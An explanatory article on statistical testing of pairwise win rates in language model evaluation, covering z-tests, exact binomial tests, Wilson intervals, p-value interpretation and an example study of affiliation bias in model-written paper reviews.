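# Testing whether a pairwise win rate differs from 50% in language model evaluation

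## Pairwise win rates and the 50% hypothesis

A pairwise win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that one language model system wins against another. An evaluator gives both systems the same prompts, and a judge picks the better answer in each pair. Two equally good systems should each win about half the time, so a win rate of 56% looks like evidence that the winner is better. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the number of comparisons, because the win rate between equal systems will often land well away from 50% by chance when there are only a handful. A hypothesis test gives the probability that two equal systems would produce a gap from 50% at least as large as the observed one.

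Evaluators mostly use pairwise comparison where no answer key exists. A program can check a sum, but it can't check whether a travel article is engaging. People used to do nearly all of this judging, and language models now do much of it. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Model judges appeared in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, slightly ahead of human evaluation at 43%. (The count includes judges that score one answer at a time, so pairwise comparison accounts for only part of it.)

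### One comparison, from prompt to tally

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a pairwise comparison. The prompt was a multiple-choice question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, with a follow-up asking for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation, answered the follow-up by listing "increasing the money supply" three times with small additions. Vicuna-13B, a version of the same model with further training on conversations, wrote a few sentences each on interest rates, inflation and employment. A third model, GPT-4, then received the questions and both sets of answers, with LLaMA's labeled "Assistant A" and Vicuna's "Assistant B". It rated A's reply as repetitive and B's as more helpful, relevant and detailed, which counts as one win for Vicuna.

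The judge's instructions set the criterion for comparing the answers. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues asks the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short explanation and then gives a verdict of A, B or a tie. An evaluator can instead ask about a single quality, which may change the verdict. For example, a terse answer can easily lose on comprehensiveness but win on directness.

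The order of the two answers also matters, because some judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position. Zheng and colleagues suggest either randomising the order or asking the judge twice with the order swapped and counting a win only when the same answer wins both times.

The system under evaluation is the candidate, and the fixed system it is compared with is the baseline. Son, Oh and colleagues describe a typical example, Arena-Hard-Auto, in *Arena-Lite*. This benchmark has 500 prompts, two for each of 250 topics, and a stored answer to each from one early version of GPT-4. Each new candidate answers the same prompts, and its answers are compared with the stored ones. Reusing the stored answers saves computation and keeps the standard constant. But Son and colleagues note that when two candidates both beat the baseline on a prompt, the result does not show which of them is better.

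After the last verdict the evaluator divides:

$$w = \frac{N_{\text{win}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

*SFT-TA* (2025), a paper on using language models to find themes in qualitative data, defines the win rate as the share of comparisons that a candidate wins over a stated baseline under a stated criterion. A candidate that wins 280 of 500 comparisons has a win rate of 56%. A tie is neither a win nor a loss, so anyone reporting a win rate also has to say how they handled ties.

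A win rate applies to one setting, meaning one combination of dataset, model size, prompt wording and so on. MT-bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, has 80 questions in eight categories. GPT-3.5's win rates against the other models in their study average 52% across the categories, which is close to even, but range from 33% on reasoning to 64% on mathematics. Some of that spread is probably luck, since each category has only ten questions.

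### The true win rate and the luck of the draw

Those ten questions matter only as a sample of the much larger population of reasoning or mathematics questions that someone might ask. The true win rate, $\theta$, is the share of comparisons the candidate would win over that whole population, with the judge, criterion and baseline unchanged. The observed win rate $w$ is an estimate of $\theta$. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for evaluation statistics, describes every model evaluation as an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate, and criticizes the literature for largely treating the result as an exact measurement.

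The null hypothesis is the hypothesis under test, here

$$H_0: \theta = 0.5$$

The null hypothesis concerns the population win rate $\theta$, not the observed win rate $w$, so an observed 53% doesn't by itself refute it. The hypothesis also doesn't require the two systems to give similar answers. If the population is half coding prompts and half writing prompts, a candidate that wins every coding prompt and loses every writing prompt satisfies it.

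Tossing a fair coin 20 times shows how much a win rate can vary by chance. If heads stands for a win by the candidate, the true win rate is 50%, and the chance of exactly $k$ heads is $\binom{20}{k}/2^{20}$. The chance of exactly ten heads is 17.6%, so more than four in five runs of 20 tosses miss an even split. The table gives the chance of missing an even split by various distances.

| Heads in 20 tosses | Share | Chance of a result at least this far from 10, in either direction |
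|---|---|---|
| 11 | 55% | 82.4% |
| 12 | 60% | 50.3% |
| 13 | 65% | 26.3% |
| 14 | 70% | 11.5% |
| 15 | 75% | 4.1% |
| 16 | 80% | 1.2% |

If two systems are equally likely to win on each prompt, one of them will win at least 60% of 20 prompts about half the time. A 60% win rate on 20 prompts is therefore weak evidence that the systems differ.

The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples, or roughly how far the estimate typically is from the true value. For the share of heads from a fair coin, it is about 11 percentage points with 20 tosses, 5 points with 100 and 2.2 points with 500. A 56% win rate is thus only 1.2 standard errors from 50% after 100 comparisons, but 2.7 after 500. This distance, measured in standard errors, is the z-statistic, which the most common test uses.

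The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. The right-hand column of the table lists p-values, such as 0.115 for 14 wins in 20. The evaluator fixes a significance level in advance, often 0.05. If the p-value is at or below that level, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result statistically significant. At the 0.05 level, 15 wins in 20 is significant and 14 is not.

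A false positive is a rejection when the true win rate is 50%. With 20 prompts and a level of 0.05, this happens in 4.1% of evaluations. A false negative is a failure to reject when the true win rate is not 50%. With small samples, false negatives are much more common than false positives. If a candidate's true win rate is 60%, the test would fail to reject in about 87% of 20-prompt evaluations. A non-significant result from a small sample is therefore very weak evidence that two systems are equal.

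A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in at least about 95% of repeated samples. For 14 wins in 20, the exact binomial method gives an interval from 46% to 88%. This interval includes 50%, in agreement with the test, but with only 20 comparisons it is so wide that the candidate could be slightly worse than the baseline or could beat it nearly nine times in ten.

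People regularly misread p-values, most often as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. For example, they take a p-value of 0.04 to mean that there is a 4% chance the systems are equal. That probability also depends on how plausible equality was before anyone collected data, whereas the p-value calculation assumes equality. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) reports a survey of 55 natural language processing researchers, 86% of whom expressed fair to complete confidence in interpreting p-values. Only a small percentage of them answered a basic question about p-values correctly.

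### Three questions behind one number

Readers tend to want a win rate to show whether the judge prefers the candidate on prompts like these, whether people would prefer it, and whether the difference is large enough to matter. A test against 50% directly addresses only the first question. Even for that question, its main assumptions are that the comparisons are independent and that the prompts are a fair sample of the population the evaluator has in mind, and an evaluation may not satisfy them.

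Whether a model judge agrees with people has to be checked separately, and the answer can differ a lot between judges. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous systems. The human votes significantly favored one system in 23 pairs. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, gave a significant result on 14 of these pairs and agreed with the human direction on 7, which is no better than guessing. Two other low-cost judges, from Anthropic and Google, gave significant results on all 23 and agreed on 22. A p-value computed from a judge's own verdicts can't show whether the judge agrees with people, because it measures only how consistently the judge favors one system. Checking that agreement requires human labels, and many evaluators don't do it. In the review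 by Yang and colleagues, 46% of the 2025 papers used a model judge, and 16% of all the 2025 papers compared their judge with human ratings.

Statistical significance also doesn't measure the size of a difference. Fourteen wins in 20 comparisons is a 70% win rate, but it is not significantly different from 50%. A candidate that wins 5,100 of 10,000 comparisons has a p-value just under 0.05, but its win rate is 51%, a difference few users would notice. The win rate is also an odd measure of size, because it reflects how often the judge prefers the candidate but not by how much. A candidate that is only slightly better on every prompt could in principle have a win rate of 100%.

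Some evaluators also require the win rate to exceed 50% by a minimum amount. *SFT-TA* required a win rate above 70% before declaring a reliable gain over its human baseline, because its power analysis found that tests on 100 paired outputs could detect effects of roughly 20 points above chance. This threshold is a sensible precaution against overclaiming from a small sample, but it does not establish how large a gain would be useful.

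### How often papers report a test

Arawjo (2026) writes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that only 16% of over 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. The figure comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of how benchmark papers define and measure what they claim to measure.

The review started from 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six large conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for papers mentioning both benchmarks and language models left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out those that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers cut these to 445. The reviewers then coded each paper with a common questionnaire, which included an item on the statistical methods used to aggregate and compare results.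 They found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16.0% of the papers, or about 71.

Under that wording, a paper with error bars and no hypothesis test counts toward the 16%, so the share with an actual test may be lower. The figure is also weak evidence about win rates in particular, because 81.3% of the papers used exact matching against a correct answer to score at least part of the benchmark, and 17.1% used model judges to do so. The coding also involved some judgement. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed on about 68% of items on average. These limitations don't make the 16% a bad estimate for academic benchmark papers as a whole, but it isn't an estimate of the share of win rates that come with a test.

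The same review found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling to choose any of their items, and 7.0% used it exclusively. Without random sampling, a conclusion about a wider population of "prompts like these" depends on the evaluator's judgement that the items are representative, and the p-value doesn't account for errors in that judgement.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), an older survey, comes closer to pairwise comparison, though with human judges. It examined 97 human-rating experiments in papers from EMNLP 2019, a major language-processing conference, and 38 of the experiments compared models directly. Of the 97, 24% included some form of significance test, while 63% marked the best result with bold type or a star. Only one paper had used a power analysis to choose its sample size.

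Testing a win rate against 50% takes little extra work once the wins are counted, and some papers do it. *SFT-TA* reports confidence intervals, binomial tests against a 50% null hypothesis and a correction for the number of conditions tested. Without such tests, a ranking can include distinctions that the data don't support. When *evalci* re-analysed a public comparison of many models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

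## The z-test of a win rate against 50%

Suppose a candidate wins 116 of 200 comparisons with its baseline and loses the other 84. Its win rate is 58%. The z-test uses only the win and loss counts. It calculates how many standard errors the win rate is from 50% and converts that distance into a p-value.

### From the binomial distribution to a z-statistic

Score each comparison 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the candidate wins each comparison with probability $\theta$, independently of the others, the number of wins in $n$ comparisons follows a binomial distribution:

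$$P(N_{\text{win}} = k) = \binom{n}{k}\,\theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}$$

A single score has variance $\theta(1-\theta)$. The variances of independent scores add, so the number of wins has variance $n\theta(1-\theta)$. The win rate $w$ is the number of wins divided by $n$, so its variance is $n\theta(1-\theta)/n^2 = \theta(1-\theta)/n$.

Under the null hypothesis $\theta = 0.5$, the variance is $0.25/n$ and the standard error is its square root, $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate this standard error from the data, because the null hypothesis fixes it. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of $w$ also gets closer to a normal curve as $n$ grows. So if the null hypothesis is true and $n$ is large,

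$$z = \frac{w - 0.5}{0.5/\sqrt{n}}$$

behaves roughly like a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two-sided p-value is $2(1 - \Phi(|z|))$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that such a draw falls below $x$. At the 0.05 level, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when $z$ is at least 1.96 in either direction.

For 116 wins in 200, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{200} = 0.0354$, or about 3.5 percentage points. The win rate is 8 points above 50%, so $z = 0.08/0.0354 = 2.26$ and the two-sided p-value is about 0.024. The formula simplifies to wins minus losses, divided by the square root of their total. Here that is $32/\sqrt{200} = 2.26$.

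The derivation rests on these assumptions:

- Every comparison ends in a win or a loss. Ties need a rule of their own.
- The comparisons are independent. Repeated judgements of one prompt, or several prompts about one document, usually violate this.
- The prompts are a random sample from the population of interest, and the judge, criterion and baseline stay the same throughout.
- The evaluator chose $n$ without looking at the results, and did not stop when the candidate happened to be ahead.
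- $n$ is large enough for the normal curve to fit.

The candidate's chance of winning can vary from prompt to prompt. If the prompts are drawn at random, each draw still has the same overall probability $\theta$ of producing a win. If the evaluator cares only about these 200 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no random variation. The formula then somewhat overstates the standard error, which makes the test conservative.

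### The exact binomial test

Only the last assumption is easy to do without. The exact binomial test uses the binomial distribution itself, as in the earlier example of 20 coin tosses. For $k$ wins, where $k$ is more than half of $n$, the two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

The doubling counts equally lopsided results in the baseline's favour. For 116 wins in 200, the p-value is about 0.028, slightly more than the z-test's 0.024. The test is called "exact" because it doesn't use the normal approximation, but it still needs the other four assumptions.

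Most of the gap between the two p-values arises because wins come in whole numbers, while the normal curve is smooth. In a bar chart of the binomial distribution, the bar for 116 wins runs from 115.5 to 116.5. The z-test measures the tail from 116 and so leaves out half of that bar. A continuity correction puts it back by reducing the distance from 50% by $1/(2n)$:

$$z_c = \frac{|w - 0.5| - \frac{1}{2n}}{0.5/\sqrt{n}}$$

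*Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling with Maximal Time-Lags* (2024) uses this version to compare scheduling algorithms. It pairs the two algorithms' results on each problem, counts the wins, drops the ties and tests the share of wins against 0.5. For 116 wins in 200, the corrected statistic is 2.19 and the p-value is 0.028, which agrees with the exact test.

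With very few comparisons, the uncorrected z-test can be badly wrong. If a candidate wins four out of four, $z$ is 2 and the p-value is 0.046, which looks significant. The exact p-value is 0.125, because two equal systems will produce a 4–0 result, one way or the other, one time in eight. No result from five or fewer comparisons can reach the 0.05 level in a two-sided exact test, because even 5–0 has a p-value of 0.0625.

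The table gives the smallest win rate significant at the 0.05 level under each test, and how often two equal systems would reach the z-test's threshold in either direction.

| Comparisons | Smallest significant result, z-test | Chance that equal systems reach it | Smallest significant result, exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 wins (64.0%) | 6.5% | 33 wins (66.0%) |
| 100 | 60 wins (60.0%) | 5.7% | 61 wins (61.0%) |
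| 200 | 114 wins (57.0%) | 5.6% | 115 wins (57.5%) |
| 500 | 272 wins (54.4%) | 5.4% | 273 wins (54.6%) |
| 1,000 | 531 wins (53.1%) | 5.4% | 532 wins (53.2%) |

At all five sizes, the z-test's threshold is one win too low to keep false positives under 5%. But with 40 comparisons, both tests require 27 wins, which equal systems reach 3.8% of the time. The z-test's actual false positive rate moves above and below 5% as $n$ changes, while the exact test's rate never exceeds 5%.

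The required margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of comparisons from 50 to 200 halves the margin from 14 points to 7. A candidate whose true win rate equals the threshold will reach it only about half the time, so a test with high power to detect a margin of that size needs more comparisons.

### Wald and Wilson intervals

A p-value of 0.028 is evidence against a 50% win rate, but it doesn't measure how much better the candidate is. A confidence interval gives a range for the win rate. The two common ways to build one from the normal approximation use different standard errors.

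The Wald interval is the one in most introductory textbooks. It takes the observed win rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the observed rate:

$$w \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

For 116 wins in 200 this standard error is 0.0349, slightly smaller than the 0.0354 computed under the null hypothesis, because $w(1-w)$ is largest when $w$ is 0.5. The interval runs from 51.2% to 64.8%. Dividing the 8-point gap by 0.0349 gives a slightly larger z-statistic, 2.29, with a p-value of 0.022.

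The Wilson interval comes from applying the z-test to every possible true win rate, not just 50%, and keeping the values that the test does not reject. Statisticians call this inverting the test. A candidate value $\theta_0$ implies its own standard error, $\sqrt{\theta_0(1-\theta_0)/n}$, so the interval contains every $\theta_0$ for which

$$\frac{|w - \theta_0|}{\sqrt{\theta_0(1-\theta_0)/n}} \le 1.96$$

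Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $\theta_0$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With $c = 1.96$ they are

$$\frac{w + \frac{c^2}{2n}}{1 + \frac{c^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{c}{1 + \frac{c^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n} + \frac{c^2}{4n^2}}$$

For 116 wins in 200, the interval runs from 51.1% to 64.6%. At the lower end, a true win rate of 51.07% would give a standard error of 3.53 points. The observed 58% is 6.93 points higher, which is 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for rejection. The centre of the interval is 57.8%, not 58%, because the formula moves the estimate slightly towards 50%. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, give a close approximation that adds two wins and two losses to the data and then uses the Wald formula. With 118 wins in 204, this also gives 51.1% to 64.6%.

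By construction, the Wilson interval excludes 50% exactly when the uncorrected z-test rejects 50%. The Wald interval can exclude 50% even when the test doesn't reject it. It excludes 50% whenever the win rate is more than $0.98/\sqrt{n + 3.84}$ away from 50%, whereas the z-test requires a distance of more than $0.98/\sqrt{n}$. The Wald threshold is therefore the one the z-test would use with almost four more comparisons. This makes no difference to the result with 200 comparisons, but it can with 40. A candidate with 26 wins in 40 has a Wald interval from 50.2% to 79.8%, which excludes 50%, and a Wilson interval from 49.5% to 77.9%, which doesn't. The z-test doesn't reject 50% either, with a p-value of 0.058, and the exact p-value is 0.081.

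Evaluators of language models use Wilson intervals in this way. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) compares a method for aligning a model at inference time with DPO, a standard way of training on preferences. Of its six win rates from 100 comparisons each, five have Wilson intervals entirely above 50%. Without ties, an interval above 50% would require at least 60 wins.

One-sided tests can appear to contradict such intervals. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the candidate is better can test the hypothesis that $\theta$ is at most 0.5, as *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) does, and count only results in the candidate's favour. *SFT-TA* combines exact one-sided tests with two-sided 95% Wilson intervals. With 59 wins in 100, the one-sided p-value is 0.044, but the Wilson interval is 49.2% to 68.1%, which includes 50%. Both calculations are correct, but the one-sided test puts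 the whole 5% error allowance on one side, while the interval splits it between two.

### What happens in small samples

Statisticians usually compare interval methods by coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. When the true win rate is 50%, every interval that excludes 50% gives a false positive, so coverage of 92% means a false positive rate of 8%.

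Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage by simulation. (CLT stands for central limit theorem.) They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They built intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true rate. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds, and the results barely changed.

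With 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was even lower in smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data many times, also did poorly in small samples. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals based on a uniform prior did well. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which inverts the exact binomial test, was too wide.

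Agresti and Coull got very similar results when they calculated the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals, again with all true rates from 0 to 1 equally likely.

| Sample size | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

For a test against 50%, these averages make the Wald interval look worse than it often is. Much of its poor coverage comes from true rates near 0 or 1. If a system gets every question right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Bowyer and colleagues show this on real data, including a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. Likewise, a candidate that wins 20 out of 20 comparisons has a Wald interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is a more sensible 83.9%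 to 100%. With 100 comparisons, the Wald interval excludes 50% for the same results that lead the z-test to reject it, and its coverage is 94.3% when the true rate is 50%.

Even when the true rate is 50%, the coverage of the 95% Wald interval is erratic. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated it for sample sizes from 10 to 50. It is 95.1% with 17 observations, 90.4% with 18 and still only 91.9% with 40. An evaluator who relied on the interval with 40 observations would therefore find a difference between equal systems about 8% of the time. The usual textbook safeguards don't prevent this. Several of the 11 popular textbooks they checked allow the interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5 or 10, and with 40 observations both are 20.

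Bowyer and colleagues criticize a test that estimates its standard error from the data, as the Wald interval does, though their paper's title might suggest a broader objection to using z-tests on a few hundred comparisons. The z-test of a win rate against 50% uses the null standard error and behaves like the Wilson interval, which they recommend and derive in their appendix from the same normal approximation. They decline to name a sample size above which the central limit theorem is safe to use, because that depends too much on the situation. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and perform no worse in large samples, which seems right.

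### Which method to use

The exact binomial test is the best default for computing the p-value. It takes one line of code (in Python's SciPy library, `binomtest(116, 200)`) and is valid for any $n$. The z-test is still useful for mental arithmetic, planning and checking other people's results. With thousands of comparisons, the two tests nearly always agree.

The Wilson interval is a good choice for estimating the range of plausible win rates at any sample size. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend it along with a Bayesian interval based on the Jeffreys prior, which gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. For larger samples, they find Wilson, Jeffreys and a general form of the Agresti-Coull shortcut so similar that they recommend the shortcut for its simplicity. They call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless coverage must be at least 95% whatever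 the true rate.

An exact test and a Wilson interval can disagree in borderline cases. For 114 wins in 200, the exact p-value is 0.056, which is not significant at the 5% level, but the 95% Wilson interval starts at 50.07% and so excludes 50%. An evaluator should decide beforehand which result to rely on. An evaluator who wants the two to agree every time can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is wider but always matches the exact two-sided test of 50%.

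A Bayesian interval suits an evaluator who wants to state a probability about the true win rate. It starts from a prior distribution over $\theta$ and updates it with the data. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every win rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After the data arrive, the distribution of $\theta$ is

$$\theta \mid \text{data} \sim \text{Beta}(1 + N_{\text{win}},\; 1 + N_{\text{loss}})$$

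For 116 wins and 84 losses, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 51.1% to 64.6%, the same as the Wilson interval to one decimal place. It also gives a 98.8% probability that the true win rate is above 50%. People often wrongly read this kind of statement into a p-value.

That probability depends on the prior. Two versions of the same model are unlikely to have a true win rate of 5% or 95%, and a prior concentrated near 50% would give a narrower interval and a more cautious conclusion. Bowyer and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch by generating data from true rates clustered around 50% and analyzing it with a uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the samples grew. A uniform prior also gives zero probability to a win rate of exactly 50%, so this method can't estimate the probability that two systems are equal.

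The Bayesian approach has a bigger advantage when the data have more structure, such as several questions about the same passage. In simulations of such clustered data, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. The Wilson interval and the exact test both assume independence, so neither accounts for the clustering.

### Testing 58% against 42%

A tempting mistake is to compare the candidate's 58% with the baseline's 42% using a test for two independent proportions. Many online calculators offer one, and an evaluator with two percentages and a sample size of 200 can easily fill in the boxes. Under the null hypothesis, the standard error of a difference between two independent proportions is

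$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{200} + \frac{0.25}{200}} = 0.05$$

The difference is 16 points, so this calculation gives $z = 0.16/0.05 = 3.2$ and a p-value of 0.0014. The correct p-value is about 17 times larger.

The two percentages are not independent, because each win for one system is a loss for the other. Their difference is $w - (1-w) = 2w - 1$, so its standard error is twice that of $w$, or 0.0707. Dividing 0.16 by 0.0707 gives 2.26, as before. The two-sample formula multiplies the standard error of $w$ by $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2, so its z-statistic is always too large by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

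This error raises the test's false positive rate from the nominal 5% to about 17%. With 200 comparisons, it makes 110 wins (a 55% win rate) look significant, although the correct z-statistic is 1.41.

The same issue comes up in opinion polling. Sense About Science USA's *Presidential Polling's Margin for Error* describes a poll in which 54.5% of respondents support a candidate and 45.5% oppose him, with a margin of error of 5 points. The margin for the difference is twice as large, 10 points, so the 9-point lead is not significant. Treating the two shares as independent would give a margin of 7.1 points and make the lead appear significant.

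A two-sample test is appropriate when the samples are separate, for example when two candidates each face the baseline on different prompts. If two systems answer the same questions and each answer is marked right or wrong on its own, the data are paired, but both systems can be right on the same question. The exact McNemar test handles this case by ignoring the questions on which both systems were right or both wrong and applying the exact binomial test to the rest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses it to compare the accuracy of two judges. The paper also applies the same kind of test to groups of items that share a text. In one comparison, one judge was ahead in 20 groups and the other in 15, for a p-value of 0.50.

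Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price for putting an interval around the difference between two paired success rates. In simulations on synthetic and real data, the method's coverage never fell below 90%. Another method gave narrower intervals on average, but its coverage dropped to 80% in the worst case.

### A published example: affiliation bias in model-written reviews

The binomial test works for any contest between two alternatives, including one used to study the judge. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth et al., 2025) investigated whether language models rate a scientific paper higher when its author works at a prestigious university. The study used 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, with six accepted and six rejected from each of 21 subfields. Nine language models reviewed the papers and rated them from 1 to 10.

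The researchers showed each paper to the models under different invented authors. Eight affiliations were highly ranked institutions such as MIT and Cambridge, and eight were lower-ranked ones such as the University of Lagos and the University of Rostock. Nothing else about the paper changed, so an unbiased reviewer should favour each group half the time, which makes 50% a natural null hypothesis. The researchers ran a two-sided binomial test for each model and reported Wilson intervals. The table lists the nine results from lowest to highest.

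| Win rate of highly ranked affiliations | 95% Wilson interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 64.5% | 57.7% to 70.8% | 0.00005 |
| 66.0% | 59.1% to 72.2% | 0.0000085 |
| 71.9% | 59.2% to 81.9% | 0.0013 |
| 83.7% | 78.3% to 88.0% | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 86.1% | 79.5% to 90.8% | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 87.9% | 77.1% to 94.0% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 90.5% | 71.1% to 97.3% | 0.00022 |
| 92.9% | 88.8% to 95.6% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
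| 94.2% | 87.1% to 97.5% | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

All nine intervals are well above 50%, so chance is a poor explanation for the direction of the preference. The intervals vary widely in width because the models often gave both groups the same rating, and those ties apparently don't count towards the win rates. The interval and p-value for the 90.5% rate match 19 wins in 21 decided papers. A Wald interval for that result would run from 77.9% to 103.0%, and a win rate can't exceed 100%. The 64.5% rate has a smaller p-value than the 90.5% rate, despite the much weaker preference, because it rests on roughly 200 decided papers.

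## P-values, significance levels and sample size

If a candidate wins 116 of 200 comparisons, the exact p-value is 0.028, so an evaluator can call its win rate "significant at the 95% confidence level". The phrase means only that the p-value is at most 0.05, which would occur in at most 5% of evaluations of two equal systems if the test's other assumptions hold.

The "95%" is easy to misread as a degree of confidence in the conclusion. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret such results, with more than 15,000 participants in total. Misreadings were common in every group. In one of the studies, 80% of methodology instructors, 90% of research psychologists and every psychology student believed at least one of six false statements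 about a significant result.

### Whether the candidate is better

The probability that a candidate with a significant win is really better depends partly on how many such candidates are better, so a significant result does not mean that this probability is 95%. Suppose a team tests 1,000 small changes to a prompt. One hundred of them raise the true win rate to 60%, and the other 900 have no effect. With about 194 comparisons per change, the test detects roughly 80 of the 100 real improvements. At the 5% significance level, about 22 of the 900 useless changes (2.5%) also win significantly, and about as many lose significantly. So about 22 of the 102 significant wins, or 22%, are false.

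Results close to the threshold are weaker evidence than this average. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculated that a p-value of exactly 0.05 favours a real effect by odds of only about 3 to 1. With that p-value, the risk of a false positive falls to 5% only if the researcher was already 87% sure the effect was real before running the experiment.

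Van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, used 45,955 results from the Cochrane database of medical reviews to estimate how large true effects usually are relative to their standard errors. Their result was more reassuring than Colquhoun's, as an effect with a p-value of 0.05 had a 93% probability of being in the right direction. The results differ mainly because Colquhoun allows for an effect of exactly zero, while van Zwet and Goodman's estimated distribution does not. Van Zwet and Goodman's approach seems better for comparing two different models, which are unlikely to have a true win rate of exactly 50%. Colquhoun's is better for testing a small change to a prompt, which may have no effect. The 93% figure comes from medicine and may not carry over to language models.

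### Whether the result will replicate

A result that is significant at the 5% level can have far less than a 95% chance of replicating. Suppose the true win rate is exactly the observed 58%, and the evaluator repeats the test on 200 new prompts. The candidate needs at least 115 wins to reach significance in the exact test, which would happen about 59% of the time. For a result that only just reached significance, the chance is about 50%, which *Exact replication*, a paper on preclinical biomedical research, compares to a coin toss.

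Even these figures are optimistic, because significant estimates are usually larger than the true effect. In van Zwet and Goodman's medical data, an exact repeat of a study had an estimated 29% chance of being significant in the same direction if the original p-value was 0.05, 50% if it was 0.005 and 64% if it was 0.001.

Two evaluations can easily differ in significance without contradicting each other. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two studies that each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Both are significant 64% of the time, and exactly one is significant 32% of the time.

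### Whether the difference is large

The 51% win rate from 10,000 comparisons in the earlier example is significant (exact p = 0.047), but a 58% win rate from 100 comparisons is not (exact p = 0.13), because its standard error is ten times as large.

The Wilson intervals are more useful. For a 51% win rate in 10,000 comparisons, the interval is 50.02% to 51.98%, so any advantage is probably tiny. For 58% in 100 comparisons, it is 48.2% to 67.2%, so the candidate could be slightly worse than the baseline or could win about two-thirds of comparisons. Readers who see only the word "significant" often miss this. In one survey that Lytsy and colleagues cover, 35% of 418 Spanish academic psychologists agreed that a significant result means the effect is important.

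### Thresholds, exact p-values and intervals

Many papers mark results with stars, typically one for a p-value below 0.05, two for below 0.01 and three for below 0.001. Stars make a large table quick to scan, but they show only the range a p-value falls in. With 200 comparisons, 114 wins give an exact p-value of 0.056 and no star, while 115 wins give 0.040 and one star.

In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar introduced the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, which gives six principles for using p-values. The statement warns against basing scientific conclusions or business decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It describes a p-value near 0.05, taken by itself, as "only weak evidence against the null hypothesis". It also says researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value they computed. Confidence intervals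 and Bayesian methods are among the possible supplements or replacements it lists.

A 2019 editorial in a journal of the American Statistical Association (ASA) went further and recommended dropping the term "statistically significant". The association's president then convened a task force, partly out of concern that readers would mistake the editorial for official policy. The *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* defends p-values and significance tests as tools that increase rigor when researchers apply them properly. It describes thresholds as helpful "when actions are required", provided that people set them according to the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision.

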